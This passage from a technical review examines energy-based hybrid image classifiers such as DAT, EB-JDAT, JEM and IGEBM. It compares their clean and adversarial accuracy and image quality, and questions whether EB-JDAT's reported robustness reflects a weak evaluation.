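Going from 40 to 50 steps lowers both accuracies by about a point and improves the images. Changing the weights of the two losses has a similar effect:

| Weight of classification loss | Weight of energy loss | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, ℓ2 | FID |
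| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.4 | 0.6 | 92.52% | 75.97% | 10.02 |
| 1 | 1 | 91.88% | 75.73% | 9.09 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 91.16% | 75.11% | 8.77 |

In the TRADES sweep, clean accuracy fell as robust accuracy rose. With DAT, both fall as the model gets better at generating images, so the trade-off is between classification and generation.

That drop in accuracy is larger on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, DAT lowered clean accuracy from 72.16% to 65.76% and robust accuracy from 47.78% to 45.94%. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, clean accuracy fell from 64.91% to 61.31% and robust accuracy stayed at 39.96%. Yin and colleagues kept the checkpoint of each model with the best FID, so a different checkpoint might have been more accurate.

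Their only ℓ∞ results are for ImageNet with a budget of 4/255. A large ConvNeXt network's clean accuracy fell from 78.25% to 76.58% and its robust accuracy from 59.40% to 57.94%, while its FID improved from 44.46 to 4.11.

These robustness figures are fairly easy to believe. The starting networks came from established adversarial training methods, and DAT changed their robustness only slightly. The model also classifies each image in a single pass at test time, without any sampling that could interfere with an attack.

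### EB-JDAT and its three terms

The highest robust accuracy reported for a hybrid at the usual ℓ∞ budget comes from *Your Classifier Can Do More*, in which Jiang, Wang and colleagues propose EB-JDAT. They model a clean image x, its perturbed copy x′ and the label y together:

log p(x, x′, y) = log p(x) + log p(x′|x) + log p(y|x, x′)

- For log p(x), EB-JDAT uses Langevin samples x̃, as JEM does, and minimises E(x) − E(x̃).
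- For log p(x′|x), it takes five steps that raise the energy of the perturbed copy, then updates the weights to minimise E(x′) − E(x).
- For log p(y|x, x′), it minimises the cross-entropy on the perturbed copy, E(x′, y) − E(x′).

Jiang and colleagues found that attacks change an image's energy much less in adversarially trained networks than in ordinary ones. The mean change was 10.18 for an ordinary network, 5.93 for JEM and 1.46 for an adversarially trained one. They concluded that bringing clean, perturbed and generated images to similar energies might combine the strengths of JEM and adversarial training.

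The differences in energy are weak evidence for this, because dividing all of a network's logits by ten shrinks the differences in E(x, y) tenfold without changing any predictions. Jiang and colleagues also assume that perturbed images lie in regions where the model assigns low probability. But they plotted E(x, y), the energy under the correct label, which an attack raises almost by definition. The probability of the image itself depends on E(x), which PGD lowered in the tests by Mirza and colleagues.

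The three terms also simplify when they have equal weights, as they do in the main experiments. If the same images enter each term, E(x) and E(x′) both cancel, which leaves

E(x′, y) − E(x̃)

This is JEAT's objective if the network processes one image at a time, because the energy of x′ "given x" is then just E(x′). On this reading, EB-JDAT differs from JEAT mainly in the attack and the training procedure, although Jiang and colleagues present their joint model of clean and perturbed images as an advance on JEAT. EB-JDAT takes five attack steps instead of one, and builds on the more stable JEM++ or SADA-JEM instead of the original JEM.

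The reported results are nevertheless far apart. All the models below are WideResNet-28-10 networks, and the budget is 8/255.

| Model | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | FID |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 96.10% | 0% | – |
| JEM | 92.90% | 4.28% | 38.40 |
| JEM++ | 93.73% | 41.06% | 37.12 |
| SADA-JEM | 96.03% | 29.63% | 17.38 |
| JEAT | 85.16% | 28.43% | 38.24 |
| EB-JDAT with JEM++ | 90.37% | 64.61% | 39.67 |
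| EB-JDAT with SADA-JEM | 90.39% | 66.30% | 27.42 |

Even if all the reported numbers are correct, hybrid models trained on adversarial examples still trade clean accuracy for robustness. Adding adversarial examples to SADA-JEM's training lowers clean accuracy by 5.6 points, raises robust accuracy by 36.7 points, and worsens the images it generates. Adding them to JEM++'s training lowers clean accuracy by 3.4 points and raises robust accuracy by 23.6 points. On CIFAR-100, EB-JDAT reaches 35.57% robust accuracy, but its clean accuracy of 68.32% is more than 12 points below the 80.73% that ordinary training achieves.

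EB-JDAT's trade-off between clean and robust accuracy would still be unusually good. Among the networks in the paper's main comparison that used only adversarial training, the most robust, LAS-AWP, has 87.74% clean and 55.52% robust accuracy. EB-JDAT used 100 passes through the ordinary training set, while Wang, Pang and colleagues needed a million generated images to reach similar figures with the same network design.

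### How far to trust EB-JDAT's robustness

Jiang and colleagues report inconsistent figures for accuracy under AutoAttack. The introduction gives 68.76%, 10.78 points above earlier methods, but the main results list 68.76% as the accuracy under PGD-20 and give 66.12% under AutoAttack, averaged over three runs. A margin of 10.78 points over LAS-AWP also matches the single-run AutoAttack figure of 66.30%, not 68.76%. About 66% is therefore the better figure for robust accuracy.

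A larger problem is where the robustness comes from. Jiang and colleagues trained the JEM++ version with some of the terms switched off.

| Terms used | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | FID |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy on perturbed images only | 88.95% | 62.96% | 173.53 |
| Cross-entropy and p(x′\|x) | 89.84% | 64.69% | 42.57 |
| All three | 90.37% | 64.61% | 39.67 |

The two energy terms together add 1.4 points of clean accuracy and 1.7 points of robust accuracy. They are essential for generating images, and they prevent training from collapsing, as it did after 41 passes without them. But they account for less than a fifth of the full JEM++ version's 9.1-point lead over LAS-AWP in robust accuracy. The version without them, which Jiang and colleagues describe as standard adversarial training, is already 7.4 points more robust than LAS-AWP.

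Standard adversarial training doesn't normally give 63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without extra images. Gowal and colleagues reached only 57.14% with the much larger WideResNet-70-16. So either something else in the set-up is very effective, or the evaluation overstates robustness. EB-JDAT's algorithm can update the weights several times on each batch, which might explain the result, but Jiang and colleagues don't test the effect of this separately.

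The scores for the older hybrids suggest a problem with the evaluation. JEM++ was not trained on adversarial examples, yet its robust accuracy in the table is 41.06%, only 3 points less than that of the adversarially trained network from Mądry's group. Yang and Ji, who developed JEM++, had found it about as robust as JEM, which has 4.28%. SADA-JEM's scores are also odd. In the comparison by Yin and colleagues, it is less robust than JEM under an ℓ2 attack, with 31.93% against 40.5%. Under the ℓ∞ attack, which allows a much larger total change, JEM drops to 4.28% but SADA-JEM only to 29.63%. Differences between trained versions of the models could explain some of this. But EB-JDAT builds on JEM++ and SADA-JEM, so if the attacks work poorly on those models, they may also work poorly on EB-JDAT.

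The supplement to *Your Classifier Can Do More* breaks down AutoAttack's results for the JEM++ version. The cross-entropy attack alone leaves 64.46% accuracy, slightly less than the 64.61% for the whole ensemble. These figures can't both come from the same model and run, because adding attacks can only lower the accuracy. FAB leaves 90.52%, slightly above the model's clean accuracy, so it fooled the model on practically no images, although the cross-entropy attack fooled it on about 2,600 within the same budget. The breakdown also includes no targeted attack, which AutoAttack normally uses to try one wrong label after another. That attack often lowers accuracy the most on adversarially trained networks.

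Other checks are more reassuring, because severe gradient masking would probably have produced different results. Accuracy under the cross-entropy attack falls from 64.46% at a budget of 8/255 to 30.63% at 16/255 and 2.29% at 32/255, so the attack works when the budget is large enough. More steps make it slightly stronger. The gradient-free Square Attack leaves accuracy at 70.72%, which is higher than under either of AutoAttack's two versions of PGD.

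One check is hard to interpret because Jiang and colleagues don't state its perturbation budget, which was probably larger than 8/255. Perturbations made for another adversarially trained network reduced EB-JDAT's accuracy to about 38%, far below its 64.5% under a direct attack. If the budgets were equal, this would normally be a clear sign of masking. However, the same perturbations reduced a TRADES network's accuracy to about 22%, much lower than such networks score at 8/255 under even the strongest attacks. At 16/255, the direct attack does more damage than the borrowed perturbations, as it should.

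The main attacks were not adapted to EB-JDAT. The code is public, so others could run the full AutoAttack, including its targeted attacks, on both the complete model and the version without energy terms. If the version without energy terms kept its 63%, the most interesting discovery would be the training procedure, not the energy model. If it fell to the usual level for adversarial training, the complete model's score would probably fall too.

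### Whether IGEBM's accuracy was the price of its robustness

IGEBM had 45.06% accuracy on clean images and 32.19% under PGD-20. EB-JDAT has about 90% on clean images and 69% under the same kind of attack with the same budget. Even if a better attack halved EB-JDAT's robust accuracy, EB-JDAT would still be more robust than IGEBM and about twice as accurate on clean images. A hybrid can therefore match IGEBM's robustness without its low clean accuracy. The 2021 ranking depended on how few hybrids there were to compare.

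Learning to generate images doesn't require accuracy as low as IGEBM's either. In DAT, it lowers both clean and robust accuracy, but only by a few points. Among the hybrids that Yin and colleagues list, EGC, which uses a diffusion model, has 95.9% clean accuracy and an FID of 3.30 on CIFAR-10. IGEBM is worse at both classification and generation, with 49.1% clean accuracy and an FID of 37.9. IGEBM's errors are more likely due to its small network, the missing classification loss and the unknown constants in its decision rule.

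The newer models don't show why IGEBM was robust, though. They are all trained with a classification loss and on attacked images, and IGEBM was trained with neither. If IGEBM was robust because it didn't use the fragile patterns that a classification loss encourages, then its robustness and its low accuracy could still have the same cause. A direct test would add a classification loss to IGEBM while keeping its network, spectral normalisation and sampling unchanged. If clean accuracy rose and robust accuracy fell towards JEM's 6%, IGEBM's robustness would have depended on its low clean accuracy. If clean accuracy rose but robust accuracy stayed near 32%, the low clean accuracy would not have been necessary for that robustness.
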